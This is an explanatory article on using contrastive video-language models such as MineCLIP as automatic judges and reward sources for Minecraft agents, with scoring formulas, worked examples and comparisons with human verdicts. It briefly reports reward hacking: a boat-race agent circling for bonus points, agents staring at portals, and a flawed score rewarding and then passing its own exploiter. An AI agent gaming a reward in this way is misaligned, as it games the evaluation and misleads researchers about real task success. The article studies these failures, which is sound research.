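# Contrastive video-language models as zero-shot judges of task success for embodied agents

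## Why an agent's success needs a judge

Contrastive video-language models are neural networks that measure how well a video clip matches a text. Researchers use them to judge whether artificial agents succeed at tasks. They record an agent attempting a task, compare the recording with a written description of the task, and take a close match as a sign of success. An early and widely used example is MineCLIP, a model for the video game Minecraft that Fan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *MINEDOJO* (2022). Such a model can score any task that someone can describe in a sentence, so nobody has to write a test for the task first. However, a video can match a sentence fairly well without showing the action it describes.

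### Embodied agents and their trajectories

An embodied agent is a program that acts in a simulated or physical world through its own observations and movements. In *Embodied AI Agents*, Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) count virtual avatars as well as robots, but exclude agents that exist only on the web without a visual form. A program that plays Minecraft using screen images as input and choosing key presses and camera turns is therefore an embodied agent.

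Each attempt at a task produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of what the agent saw and did. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a trajectory as an alternating sequence of world states and actions. Each state is a full description of the world, including the contents of the agent's pack. A model that judges from a video of the same attempt has only what the camera showed.

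Many embodied agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Supplying the reward is easy for one game with a score, but an agent that should do hundreds of different things on request needs hundreds of reward functions. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) describes that need as a key limit on building generalist agents.

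### Why Minecraft

The problem is hard to avoid in Minecraft, which has no score to maximise and no fixed story. Players explore a computer-generated landscape, dig up materials, make tools from them and build whatever they like. Fan and colleagues chose the game for this open-endedness. They collected more than 730,000 Minecraft videos from YouTube, about 33 years of footage, in which players describe what they are doing as they play. Few other virtual worlds have so much video with matching speech.

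In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) give another reason for choosing Minecraft. It let them design tasks whose reward functions, like those of real-world tasks, are too hard to write down.

Minecraft is still used to test current systems. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, used 50 tasks from MineDojo, the task collection and simulator built by Fan and colleagues, to test their agent on a game absent from its gameplay training. Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCraft*, gave four frontier agent systems a screen, a keyboard and a mouse in a Minecraft world that kept running while the agents computed their next actions. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 30.3 points out of 100 on eight survival stages, and no system fully solved any task. Agents that fail this often leave many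 half-finished attempts, and someone has to judge how much credit each one deserves.

### Tasks a simulator can check, and tasks it cannot

MineDojo divides its tasks by how an agent's success can be determined. Each of its 1,581 programmatic tasks comes with a success function, a short piece of code that reads the state of the simulated world, without needing images, and returns yes or no. In the cow-milking task, for example, the agent starts near some animals with an empty bucket and succeeds once there is milk in its inventory.

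The 1,560 creative tasks, which include racing on a pig's back and building a haunted house that has a zombie in it, have no function that checks for success. Fan and colleagues wrote 216 of them by hand, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and got the other 302 from the language model GPT-3. Success at a task like "build a house" is hard to check with code because people can recognise a house but have a hard time saying how they do it. A programmer could require four walls, a roof and a door, but the code would then reject a good house dug into a hillside and might accept a sealed box with a door on it.

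The division depends on whether the simulator can readily check success, and has little to do with difficulty. Defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, can take a human player many days, but the simulator can confirm it at once. Finding an ocean is far simpler, but Fan and colleagues class it as creative because the simulator doesn't record where the oceans are in a randomly generated world, and searching all the blocks would take too much computation. The creative group therefore includes clear tasks that are impractical to check, as well as vague ones like the house.

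The obvious alternative is to ask people. In the competition that Shah and colleagues ran, agents had to find a cave, make a waterfall, pen up village animals and build a village house. Human contractors watched videos of two agents at a time and picked the one that had done better. Ten teams entered all four tasks, and the organisers needed thousands of these comparisons to get a stable ranking. The SIMA Team use three methods, depending on the environment. In research environments, they read the state of the world directly. Commercial games rarely expose that state, so there they use software to detect on-screen text that indicates success. Where neither method works, people watch the video, and because raters disagree, the team collects five independent ratings per video.

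Human ratings are practical for a final evaluation but not as a reward during training. Fan and colleagues' agents receive a reward at every time step, and training is long enough that one part of the procedure repeats only every 100,000 steps. The judge that supplies this reward has to be automatic, and for creative tasks it has to work from the video.

### How a model learns to match pictures with words

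MineCLIP's method comes from CLIP, a model for still images that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

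Before training, the arrows point in arbitrary directions. Contrastive training takes a batch of N pictures with their N captions and compares every picture with every caption. N of these combinations are true pairs and the other N² − N are mismatches, so a batch of four gives four true pairs and twelve mismatches. It then adjusts both encoders so that the arrows of true pairs point in more similar directions and the arrows of mismatched pairs point in less similar ones. For MineCLIP, Fan and colleagues replaced each picture with a 16-frame video clip and each caption with the words a YouTube narrator spoke at about that moment.

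The usual measure of agreement between two embeddings is cosine similarity. For a clip embedding v and a text embedding t it is

cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖),

where v · t is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and ‖v‖ is the length of the arrow. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. With only two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Rocamonde and colleagues use this number as it stands: the reward at any moment is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the current image and its embedding of the task description. More generally, any number computed from the embeddings to express how well a clip or trajectory matches a text is an alignment score. MineCLIP's own scoring rules are more elaborate.

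This training teaches the model to tell the right caption from the other captions in the batch, most of which are about something else. If the clip shows a sheep and the other captions mention lava, diamonds and a boat, recognising the sheep is enough. A batch will rarely contain two clips that differ only in whether the player finishes the job. Narrators also tend to announce what they are about to do, so the words "shear this sheep" can accompany footage from before the shearing. The training therefore only weakly favours distinguishing completed actions from unfinished ones, though the resulting model may still do so.

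Researchers call such a model a zero-shot judge when it scores a task without any training specific to that task. To judge shearing, it gets the video and the sentence, but no labelled examples of successful and failed attempts. MineCLIP qualifies even though it was trained on a great deal of Minecraft footage, very likely including sheep, because it was not taught to tell success from failure. "Zero-shot" describes only the judge, and the agent may still practise the task for a very long time.

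### Grading a recording and rewarding an agent

An alignment score has two uses, and they ask different things of it.

In grading, the judge scores a recording of the finished attempt, and the researcher usually counts the attempt as a success if the score clears a threshold. A false positive is a failure scored as a success, and a false negative is a success scored as a failure. Either error makes the reported success rate wrong but doesn't change the agent.

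When the score is used as a reward, its errors affect what the agent learns. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) applies the same two terms here: a false positive rewards an unintended trajectory, and a false negative withholds reward from a correct one. An unintended trajectory can have a high cosine similarity to the instruction and still fail to carry it out. Reinforcement learning searches for behavior that earns reward, so an agent may well find such trajectories and keep repeating them. Shah and colleagues recall the best-known example of this from another game, a boat race in which the agent learned to circle forever collecting bonus points instead of finishing. Fan and colleagues saw a subtler case with MineCLIP. When they used its raw output as the reward for tasks about static objects, such as finding a portal, the agent could learn to stare at the object instead of approaching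 it.

A model that judges clips well may not be useful for training an agent. In the competition of Shah and colleagues, the team NotYourRL trained a reward model on pairs of clips. Instead of using human raters, the team ranked the clips by rule, placing human play above the agent's play, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. But training an agent on the model's output brought no visible improvement, so guiding an agent was apparently much harder than telling good clips from bad ones. The team left that agent out of its final entry.

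Some researchers keep guiding the agent separate from judging its success. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) uses the MineCLIP score as guidance, rewarding the agent only when the score reaches a new high for the episode, and gives a separate reward of +1 when the simulator finds the wanted item in the inventory. Fan and colleagues could not use an inventory check for their creative tasks, so MineCLIP supplied both the reward during training and the verdict afterwards. This is a little uncomfortable, since an agent that learned to exploit a flaw in the score could be judged successful because of the same flaw. It therefore matters a good deal how closely MineCLIP's verdicts agree with those of people.

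### The agent, the shears and the sheep

One of MineDojo's programmatic tasks is to harvest wool from a sheep, with shears in hand and a sheep nearby. MineCLIP scores the video against the task prompt, "shear a sheep". Suppose the agent walks over to the sheep and stands in front of it holding the shears, and the recording ends with the wool still on the sheep.

The simulator state makes the failure easy to detect, because there is no wool in the inventory. The failure is harder to detect from the video, because nearly everything the prompt suggests is on the screen. This is a context-only clip, meaning that it shows the right place, objects or tools, but not the completed action.

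The agent did cross the field, so the attempt also contains partial progress, meaning real steps towards a task that the agent has not completed. Partial progress is easy to confuse with context, which is what appears in the frames, however the agent came to be there. An agent that started the episode facing the sheep and then did nothing would produce much the same 16 frames without having made any progress.

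For grading, a clip of a failed attempt must score on the failing side of the threshold, however close the agent came. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests a generative judge (a model that takes the recording as input and answers in text) on robots, treats a false success as the harmful kind of error because the robot either misses a retry it needed or stops an action too early.

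When the aim is to reward an agent, there is a good case for rewarding partial progress, because an agent that gets nothing until it has sheared the sheep may never stumble on the right sequence of actions. The rewards that Fan and colleagues wrote by hand include this kind of partial credit. In the cow task, the agent gets 10 points for each unit of distance by which it beats its closest approach so far, and 200 when it gets the milk. The reward for the sheep task has a similar form. The agent therefore gets a small reward for walking up to the animal but nothing more for standing there. The benchmark software from Xie and colleagues also gives partial credit for each checkpoint that an agent passes, but it counts a task as solved only when the agent has passed them all.

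*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* proposes a binary reward, with no intermediate scores, to reduce false positives. *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (2025) instead favours a smooth curve of scores that starts low, peaks as the action is completed and falls once the next action begins. In its example video, someone opens a cupboard and then does something else, but the scores from DecisionNCE, an existing model, keep rising after the cupboard is open.

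On any of these views, it would be wrong to score the clip as high as a real shearing. Doing so would count a failed attempt as a success and leave the agent with no reason to use the shears. The clip should score low if the score is used as a verdict, and low or middling if it is used as a reward. How contrastive models actually score the clip has to be tested, and the result may depend on the rule that turns two embeddings into a score.

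## How MineCLIP turns a clip and a sentence into a score

MineCLIP produces only embeddings, one for each 16-frame clip and one for each sentence. Researchers add a rule that turns the embeddings into a score, and different groups have chosen different rules. With the same model, one rule can give an agent standing in front of an unshorn sheep a nearly perfect score, while another can give it zero.

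### Training clips and the loss

Fan and colleagues trained MineCLIP on 640,000 pairs of a video clip and a transcript passage. To find the passages, they searched YouTube transcripts for words from a list of Minecraft entities, blocks and items. They extended each match to a random length of 16 to 77 tokens (words or parts of words). They then centred a clip on a random moment within the passage and gave it a random length of 8 to 16 seconds. During training, the model received 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip.

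This procedure guarantees that every text names something from the game, but the text may not describe an action, and any action it does describe may not be on the screen.

Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, found that most videos in the same database contain irrelevant material and that the speech often doesn't match the picture. To imitate MineCLIP's original training, they trained a model of the same design on 640,000 clips drawn at random from the released data. On a held-out test set, the model ranked a clip's own transcript first 11.1% of the time and in the top ten 32.4% of the time. Training on cleaner data raised those figures to 12.7% and 37.9% at best. The scores are low partly because some transcripts are chatter that a human may not be able to match to the right clip either.

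Nobody outside the original team can retrain MineCLIP on exactly the same clips. The official code page, MineDojo's *MineCLIP*, provides the trained weights. For the data, it lists only a larger set of clips, identified by keyword, video and timestamp, from which researchers can draw their own sample.

Training adjusts the model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. MineCLIP's loss is InfoNCE, which Jiang and colleagues write out for Minecraft clips. For a clip embedding v and the embedding t⁺ of its own transcript, the central quantity is

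NCE(v, t⁺) = exp(v · t⁺ / λ) / Σ exp(v · t / λ).

The sum runs over the clip's own transcript and every other transcript in the batch. If every embedding has length 1, as in CLIP, v · t is the cosine similarity. The fraction can be read as the probability that the model assigns to the right transcript. The loss adds up −log NCE over the batch, once for matching each clip to its transcript and once for matching each transcript to its clip.

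Assigning the right transcript a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while assigning it 0.99 adds only 0.01. So once recognising the sheep is enough to pick the right transcript, detecting whether the wool came off barely lowers the loss further. Fan and colleagues trained with 64 pairs on each of eight processors, so each clip's transcript competed with at most 511 others. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, which are much more likely to contain near-duplicates.

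The constant λ, called the temperature, sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, CLIP learns the multiplier 1/λ during training, starting from about 14, with a cap at 100. At 100, a text whose similarity is 0.02 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable.

### From sixteen frames to one embedding

MineCLIP's design resembles that of *CLIP4Clip*, an earlier model for video search. Luo, Ji and colleagues (2021) built *CLIP4Clip* by adapting CLIP from still images to video. They studied, among other things, whether image features alone are enough and how a model should handle the order of frames. Fan and colleagues kept the general plan, in which one network processes each frame separately and another combines the results.

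The frame encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into small squares and computes how they relate to one another. It takes a picture of 160 by 256 pixels, cuts it into 160 squares, each 16 pixels wide, and outputs 512 numbers. Fan and colleagues started from CLIP's published weights and retrained only the last two layers, so most of the encoder's processing was learned from CLIP's 400 million captioned images, not from Minecraft.

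A second component, the aggregator, turns the 16 lists into one. Fan and colleagues built two versions. MineCLIP[avg] takes the plain average,

v = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₆) / 16,

where f₁ to f₁₆ are the frame features. The average is the same in whatever order the frames come. A clip of a player laying a carpet therefore gets the same embedding as that clip played backwards, with the carpet disappearing. MineCLIP[attn] instead passes the sequence through a small transformer of two layers, which can weigh the frames against one another and use their order. It runs more slowly, and Fan and colleagues found that it generally gives a better reward signal. In both versions, two small extra layers then refine the result. At the start of training these layers leave their input almost unchanged.

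Even the transformer version can use the order of events only if the clip contains them. An agent's score at each step comes from its latest 16 frames, which cover much less time than the training clips did. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023), which describes a Minecraft agent that follows short instructions, uses recordings at 20 frames per second, so 16 consecutive frames last 0.8 seconds. In the training clips, neighbouring frames were half a second to a full second apart. A 0.8-second clip can show a sheep before and after shearing, which takes a single click, but it can show only a fragment of building a fence.

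The agent's own movements widen the gap between the videos MineCLIP was trained on and the ones it scores. Fan and colleagues observed that agents in training jerk the camera about in a way that human players on YouTube don't, and that this makes the reward signal much worse. They added a penalty for abrupt changes of action.

Consecutive clips share 15 of their 16 frames, so the program can store the frame features and run the large encoder only on the newest frame. This makes frequent scoring practical, but MineCLIP has 150 million parameters and still needs far more computation than a few lines of reward code.

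### The text encoder

The text encoder is a 12-layer transformer, also taken from CLIP with only the last two layers retrained. It converts the prompt to lower case, splits it into tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, and produces an embedding the same length as the clip's. The task prompt stays fixed while the agent plays, so the program computes this embedding only once.

The encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (the CLIP paper gives 76 for its own model). "Shear a sheep" uses only a few, so the limit matters only for long task descriptions. Short prompts raise a different difficulty, because the transcripts used to train MineCLIP had at least 16 tokens. A three-word command is closer to the image captions in CLIP's original training than to a YouTube narrator's speech.

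### Scores that depend on competing prompts

The raw probability is the basis of Fan and colleagues' reward rules. The researcher supplies the task prompt together with some negative prompts, which are texts describing other tasks. For "shear a sheep", the negative prompts may include "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". MineCLIP computes the similarity of the clip to each prompt, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

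P = exp(k · s) / (exp(k · s) + Σ exp(k · sᵢ)).

Here s is the clip's similarity to the task prompt, the sᵢ are its similarities to the negative prompts, and k is the multiplier 1/λ. This is the InfoNCE fraction again, except that prompts chosen by the researcher replace the transcripts in the batch.

P measures only how much better the clip matches the task prompt than the other prompts on the list, so it is not the probability that the agent succeeded. It depends only on the differences between the similarities. A clip with a similarity of 0.10 to the task prompt and 0.04 to every negative prompt gets the same P as one with 0.28 and 0.22, although the first clip hardly matches any of the prompts.

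Using P itself as the reward is the rule that Fan and colleagues call DIRECT-Naive. Its drawback is that an agent looking at nothing in particular still collects something. With four equally bad prompts, P is 0.25, and 200 idle steps bring in a total of 50. The DIRECT rule removes this income:

r = max(P − 1/N, 0).

N is the number of prompts, including the task prompt, and 1/N is the probability of picking the right one by guessing. A clip gets a score of zero if the probability MineCLIP assigns to the task prompt is no higher than 1/N.

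DIRECT is now fairly standard. Jiang and colleagues use it unchanged, and *FOUNDER* (2025) does the same to reward a comparison agent that learns from recorded play. *RL-GPT* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) takes 31 negative prompts from MineDojo's programmatic tasks, so N is 32 and the reward is max(P − 1/32, 0). The highest possible reward is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.75 with four prompts and about 0.97 with 32, so a score of 0.7 is near the maximum with four prompts but well below it with 32.

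DIRECT gives a reward at every step for as long as the match lasts, which is how agents came to stare at portals instead of walking up to them. For tasks about static objects, Fan and colleagues therefore replaced it with DELTA, the change in P since the previous step:

r(t) = P(t) − P(t − 1).

An agent that stares at a portal now earns nothing after the first moment, and one that looks away loses what it gained. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate values of P cancel out, so the rewards add up to the last P minus the first. The cancellation is not quite exact when later rewards are slightly discounted, as they usually are in reinforcement learning. DELTA thus favours agents that end the attempt with a good match on the screen.

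### Scores without competing prompts

DECKARD, the agent in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep*, learns from a score with no negative prompts in its formula. The reward is

r(t) = 0.005 × max(0, m(t) − 21),

where m(t) is the average MineCLIP alignment score over the latest 50 steps. The agent receives it only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode. A probability could never exceed 21, so the underlying score is apparently a cosine similarity multiplied by 100. Subtracting 21 then has a similar purpose to subtracting 1/N in DIRECT, except that the baseline is a fixed number instead of a comparison with other texts.

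Lifshitz and colleagues also leave out negative prompts, and they look at the whole episode at once. They compute the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity, between the goal and every 16-frame clip, and keep the smallest:

d = min over t of [1 − cos(v(t), g)].

The goal embedding g can come from a sentence, which only names the action, or from another clip, which shows it completed. To choose a goal clip, the recordings were searched for the clips nearest to a text prompt, and one that clearly shows the task completed was then selected by hand.

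This rule has no threshold and does not determine whether an episode succeeded. Lifshitz and colleagues used it to compare episodes, checking whether an episode came closest to a given goal when the agent was pursuing that goal rather than another. This held for nine of the 11 tasks. The two exceptions involved pairs that look much alike: digging versus collecting dirt, and swimming versus going underwater.

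### The same two clips under different rules

The similarities in this example are illustrative, not measured. In the context-only clip, the agent stands in front of the sheep holding the shears. This clip has a similarity of 0.28 with both "shear a sheep" and "hunt a sheep", and 0.22 with each of two prompts about cows. In the other clip, the agent shears the sheep, which raises the similarity with "shear a sheep" to 0.30 and leaves the other three unchanged. This small difference fits Jiang and colleagues' observation that MineCLIP's reward is similarly high whenever the target animal is in the frame.

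With a multiplier of 100, the four similarities of the context-only clip become 28, 28, 22 and 22. Only differences matter, so it is simplest to subtract the largest number before taking exponentials. That gives 1, 1, 0.0025 and 0.0025, and so

P = 1 / 2.005 = 0.50, and r = 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

For the finished action, the numbers are 30, 28, 22 and 22, and the exponentials are 1, 0.135, 0.0003 and 0.0003. This gives P = 1 / 1.136 = 0.88 and r = 0.63. DIRECT separates the clips well here, with the unfinished attempt getting about 40% of the finished one's score.

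Suppose the researcher had kept the same clips and model but chosen three alternative prompts unrelated to sheep, each matching both clips at 0.22. The context-only clip would then score 0.743 and the clip of the finished action 0.749. Both scores are close to the maximum of 0.75 because "shear a sheep" matches much better than the alternatives as soon as a sheep is in view. The table shows these and a few other choices of prompts, with every prompt about cows or other unrelated things at 0.22.

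| Negative prompts | DIRECT score, context-only clip | DIRECT score, finished action |
|---|---|---|
| "hunt a sheep" and two about cows | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| three unrelated | 0.743 | 0.749 |
| 31 unrelated | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| "hunt a sheep" and 30 unrelated | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| "look at a sheep" and two about cows | 0 | 0.25 |

A list of negative prompts evidently needs to include a relevant one, however long it is. With 31 unrelated prompts, the number Liu and colleagues use, the context-only clip still gets 94% of the finished action's score. Replacing one of the 31 with "hunt a sheep" lowers that to 54%.

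The last row assumes that "look at a sheep" matches both clips at 0.30, since both show someone looking at a sheep. It matches the context-only clip better than the task prompt does, so that clip's score drops to zero. Zero is correct as a verdict on a failed attempt, but as a reward it gives no credit for partial progress. The finished action's score also drops, to 0.25, which is what the failed attempt scored in the first row. Under DIRECT, then, unrelated negative prompts tend to make partial progress look like success, while negative prompts that closely describe the scene can hide partial progress and lower the scores of real successes.

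If the multiplier were CLIP's starting value of about 14 instead of 100, the prompts in the first row would score 0.10 and 0.17. The ranking would stay the same, but the ratio between the scores would change, and a threshold that worked at one setting would not work at the other.

In the same attempt, with the first row's prompts, DELTA gives the agent 0.25 for turning from empty grass (P = 0.25) to the sheep (P = 0.50) and another 0.38 for using the shears. If the agent stands there without shearing, it earns nothing more. Once the shearing leaves the 16-frame window, P can fall back to 0.50, and the agent then loses the 0.38. This doesn't happen if the episode has already ended or the shorn sheep itself keeps the match high.

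Without a softmax, the successful attempt's lead of 0.02 stays small. Under the rule of Lifshitz and colleagues, the distance is 0.72 for the failed attempt and 0.70 for the successful one. In DECKARD, an agent that has faced the sheep for 50 steps has an average score of 28, which converts to 0.035. If 16 of those 50 scores come from clips that show the shearing, the average rises to 28.64, which converts to 0.038.

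Whether these amounts are negligible beside DECKARD's separate reward of 1 for obtaining the item depends on how often the agent receives them. Suppose the agent has been looking at grass, with a score of 22, and turns to the sheep. If the "new maximum" refers to the score of the latest clip, there is one new maximum, and the agent receives about 0.006. If it refers to the 50-step average, that average sets a new maximum at each of the next 50 steps, and the agent receives a total of about 1.0, as much as it gets for obtaining the wool.

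### Averaging over a trajectory

To judge creative tasks, Fan and colleagues needed a single yes or no for each trajectory. They had human annotators put together 100 successful and 100 failed attempts per task, ran MineCLIP on each to get a reward r(t) at every step, and took the average over the T steps of the trajectory:

S = (r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)) / T.

They then applied K-means clustering with K = 2 to all the averages for a task. This splits the averages into two groups so that each lies as near as possible to the mean of its own group. The threshold δ is the midpoint between the two group means, and an attempt counts as a success if S is greater than δ. These verdicts agreed closely with the human labels on the four tasks in the main test.

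An average gives every moment equal weight, and most of an attempt is not the finished action. Take the context-only clip at 0.25 and the finished action at 0.63, and suppose that 5% of the clips in a successful attempt show the shearing while the rest show the agent facing the sheep. The attempt averages

0.05 × 0.63 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.27,

against 0.25 for an attempt in which the agent never uses the shears. A difference of 0.38 between single clips has shrunk to 0.02. With the three unrelated negative prompts, it would be 0.0003.

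K-means can separate successes from failures even when the gap between their scores is small, because it sets the threshold from the data. If all 100 successes average 0.27 and all 100 failures average 0.25, the threshold falls at 0.26 and every verdict is right. Errors appear when the failures differ from one another. Suppose that in 50 of them the agent stands in front of the sheep and the score averages 0.25, and in the other 50 it never finds a sheep and the score averages 0. The large gap is now between finding a sheep and not finding one, so K-means puts the successes and the near misses in one group, with a mean of 0.263. The threshold falls at 0.13, and all 50 near misses become false positives.

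K-means does not use the human labels, but the threshold it produces depends on the mixture of attempts. It works well on a set with equal numbers of clear successes and clear failures. If the threshold were recomputed on 200 failures of varying quality, K-means would still form two groups, and the better failures would count as successes.

The result also depends on which reward formula is used in the average. Fan and colleagues don't name it, referring only to "step-wise rewards". They trained their agents on the creative tasks with DELTA. If they also used DELTA for evaluation, the average would reduce to the last P minus the first, divided by the number of steps. The middle of the attempt would then not affect the verdict, whereas every step counts with DIRECT.

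Averaging DIRECT scores can rank a success below a failure. An agent that spends half its attempt searching, with a score of zero, then approaches the sheep for 45% of the time and shears it in the last 5%, averages 0.14. One that starts beside the sheep and never touches it averages 0.25. The minimum distance that Lifshitz and colleagues use depends only on the best clip, so it would rank these attempts correctly, with 0.70 for the success and 0.72 for the failure. But a single misleading clip can determine that distance, and longer episodes contain more clips that might mislead.

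## Agreement with human verdicts on recorded behaviour

Three research groups have compared MineCLIP's scores with people's judgements of the same recordings. Agreement ranges from perfect to worse than guessing, depending on the tasks, the recordings and the question people answered.

Most of these results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of the attempts scored as successes that really succeeded. Recall is the share of the real successes that the judge scored as successes. Their harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 100, works out as

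F1 = 100 × 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of successes scored correctly, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives. If half of the attempts are successes, a judge that calls every attempt a success gets 66.7, and tossing a coin gets about 50.

### Telling successes from failures

Fan and colleagues compared MineCLIP's verdicts with human labels on four creative tasks, using 100 successes and 100 failures per task. They later added five more complicated tasks, using YouTube videos instead of recorded attempts. The table gives the F1 scores of both versions of MineCLIP and of the original CLIP, which had no Minecraft training.

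| Task | Recordings | MineCLIP[attn] | MineCLIP[avg] | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nether portal | labelled attempts | 98.7 | 100.0 | 48.7 |
| Find an ocean | labelled attempts | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Dig a hole | labelled attempts | 99.4 | 100.0 | 80.6 |
| Lay carpet | labelled attempts | 97.4 | 98.4 | 54.1 |
| Ride a minecart | YouTube | 95.9 | 96.9 | 70.0 |
| Build a fence | YouTube | 91.4 | 83.1 | 24.5 |
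| Build a swimming pool | YouTube | 85.0 | 94.7 | 71.7 |
| Build a farm | YouTube | 78.7 | 73.4 | 62.5 |
| Build a house | YouTube | 63.7 | 37.4 | 52.9 |

With 100 real successes, one wrong verdict lowers the F1 score to 99.5 and five lower it to about 97.5. MineCLIP therefore got at most about five of the 200 attempts wrong on any of the first four tasks. (Some of the figures, such as 99.4, are impossible with exactly 100 successes and 100 failures, so the real counts may have been slightly uneven.)

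On all four tasks, the version that averages the frames does at least as well as the version that can use their order, so these tests evidently didn't require a judge to use the order of events within a clip.

CLIP's score of 98.4 for finding an ocean suggests that this task needs little more than recognising water. Fan and colleagues think CLIP does well here because real and Minecraft oceans have similar textures. An agent facing the ocean has also already found it, so almost no failed attempts show the right scene.

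The portal task leaves more room for a near miss. Fan and colleagues define it as finding the portal, moving close and then going through it, although the prompt says only "find a nether portal". An attempt that ends in front of the portal would be a good test of the judge, but they don't say how the annotators found the 100 failures or how many came that close. If most of the failures show an agent wandering across grass, the judge could get nearly every verdict right just by recognising a portal.

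A test with equal numbers of successes and failures can still be hard. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 50 successes and 50 failures by real robots and matched the human label on 78 of the 100, with an F1 score of 75.

### Five harder tasks

For each of the five harder tasks, Fan and colleagues labelled 50 segments of YouTube video and ran MineCLIP on them "against a negative set". This could mean videos of other activities or a list of negative prompts. If it means videos, MineCLIP could do well just by recognising the subject.

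Riding a minecart is the easiest of the five tasks for both versions of MineCLIP, probably because the cart and rails stay in view throughout, so almost any 16 frames show the task. A short clip of someone building a house may show only a few planks going into a wall, and finished houses vary widely. If half of the videos were successes, labelling every video a house would score 66.7, which is higher than either version of MineCLIP scores. The averaging version also does worse on houses than CLIP.

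The order of frames may help in judging building tasks. The attention version leads by 26 points on houses and 8 on fences, but the averaging version leads by almost 10 points on swimming pools, which players also build. With only 50 segments per task, a few videos can make a difference of several points.

The YouTube segments also resemble MineCLIP's training footage and lack the jerky camera movement of agents in training, so an agent's clumsy attempt at a house may well be harder for MineCLIP to judge than a YouTuber's. Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP a proof of concept for automatic evaluation and describe human judgement as a useful and important alternative.

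### Choosing the better of two attempts

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether MineCLIP could identify the better of two attempts at the same task. Their paper, *MCU*, presents a Minecraft benchmark with thousands of small tasks. For this test, they collected 500 recordings of agents and human players attempting 60 tasks. They recruited 20 expert players, who had all passed a quiz on the game, to judge the recordings.

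The players watched two recordings side by side and chose "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad". Zheng and colleagues kept only the 236 pairs where the answer was A or B. This should make the test easier, because it removes pairs with no clear winner. The table shows how well MineCLIP and three versions of AutoEval, a generative judge, predicted the players' choices, again as F1 scores.

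| Judge | Survive | Build | Craft | Mine | Explore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| AutoEval with MiniCPM | 65 | 43 | 80 | 59 | 53 | 60.0 |
| AutoEval with JarvisVLA | 73 | 62 | 73 | 84 | 65 | 71.4 |
| AutoEval with GPT-4o | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

MineCLIP ties with GPT-4o on mining and slightly outperforms MiniCPM, a smaller open model, on building. It does far worse than a coin toss on survival and exploration. Zheng and colleagues conclude that it struggles with "complex event-level semantics", meaning what happens in a video rather than what is visible in it.

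A judge that chose at random would score about 50, so random guessing wouldn't explain MineCLIP's score of 0. MineCLIP may have consistently rated the worse attempt higher. For example, an agent that explores well keeps changing its view, while the video of one that stands still in front of a fine landscape may match the prompt throughout. Alternatively, MineCLIP may have given the same answer nearly every time. If the F1 score treats "A is better" as the positive answer, a judge that always chooses B gets 0, even though it is right whenever B is better.

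Some of the errors may also come from the scoring rule and not from the embeddings. Zheng and colleagues explain that AutoEval chooses by comparing its grades for the two recordings, but they give no rule for MineCLIP. They may have used the average score over the attempt, the score of the best single clip or something else, with or without negative prompts. An average of DIRECT scores can rank a quick failure above a slow success. The result still counts against using MineCLIP for such comparisons without much tuning.

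### How AutoEval grades a recording

In the first of AutoEval's two stages, a language model uses the task description to write criteria under six headings: task progress, action control, material usage, efficiency, error recognition and creative attempts. For "dig three holes and fill one", an example from the model's instructions, the criteria for progress are whether the agent is digging, whether it digs three holes and whether it fills one. Zheng and colleagues added this stage because GPT-4o graded worse without such criteria in preliminary experiments.

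In the second stage, a vision-language model receives the criteria and every 30th frame of the recording, which is one frame per 1.5 seconds of play. It must list evidence from the video under each heading and then give a grade. The grades run from "very poor" to "excellent" and correspond to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

In one published example, the agent stacked two snow blocks and put a carved pumpkin on top, but no snow golem appeared. AutoEval recorded this and graded the task progress as partial. It also marked the agent down for placing unnecessary blocks and for not correcting the pumpkin.

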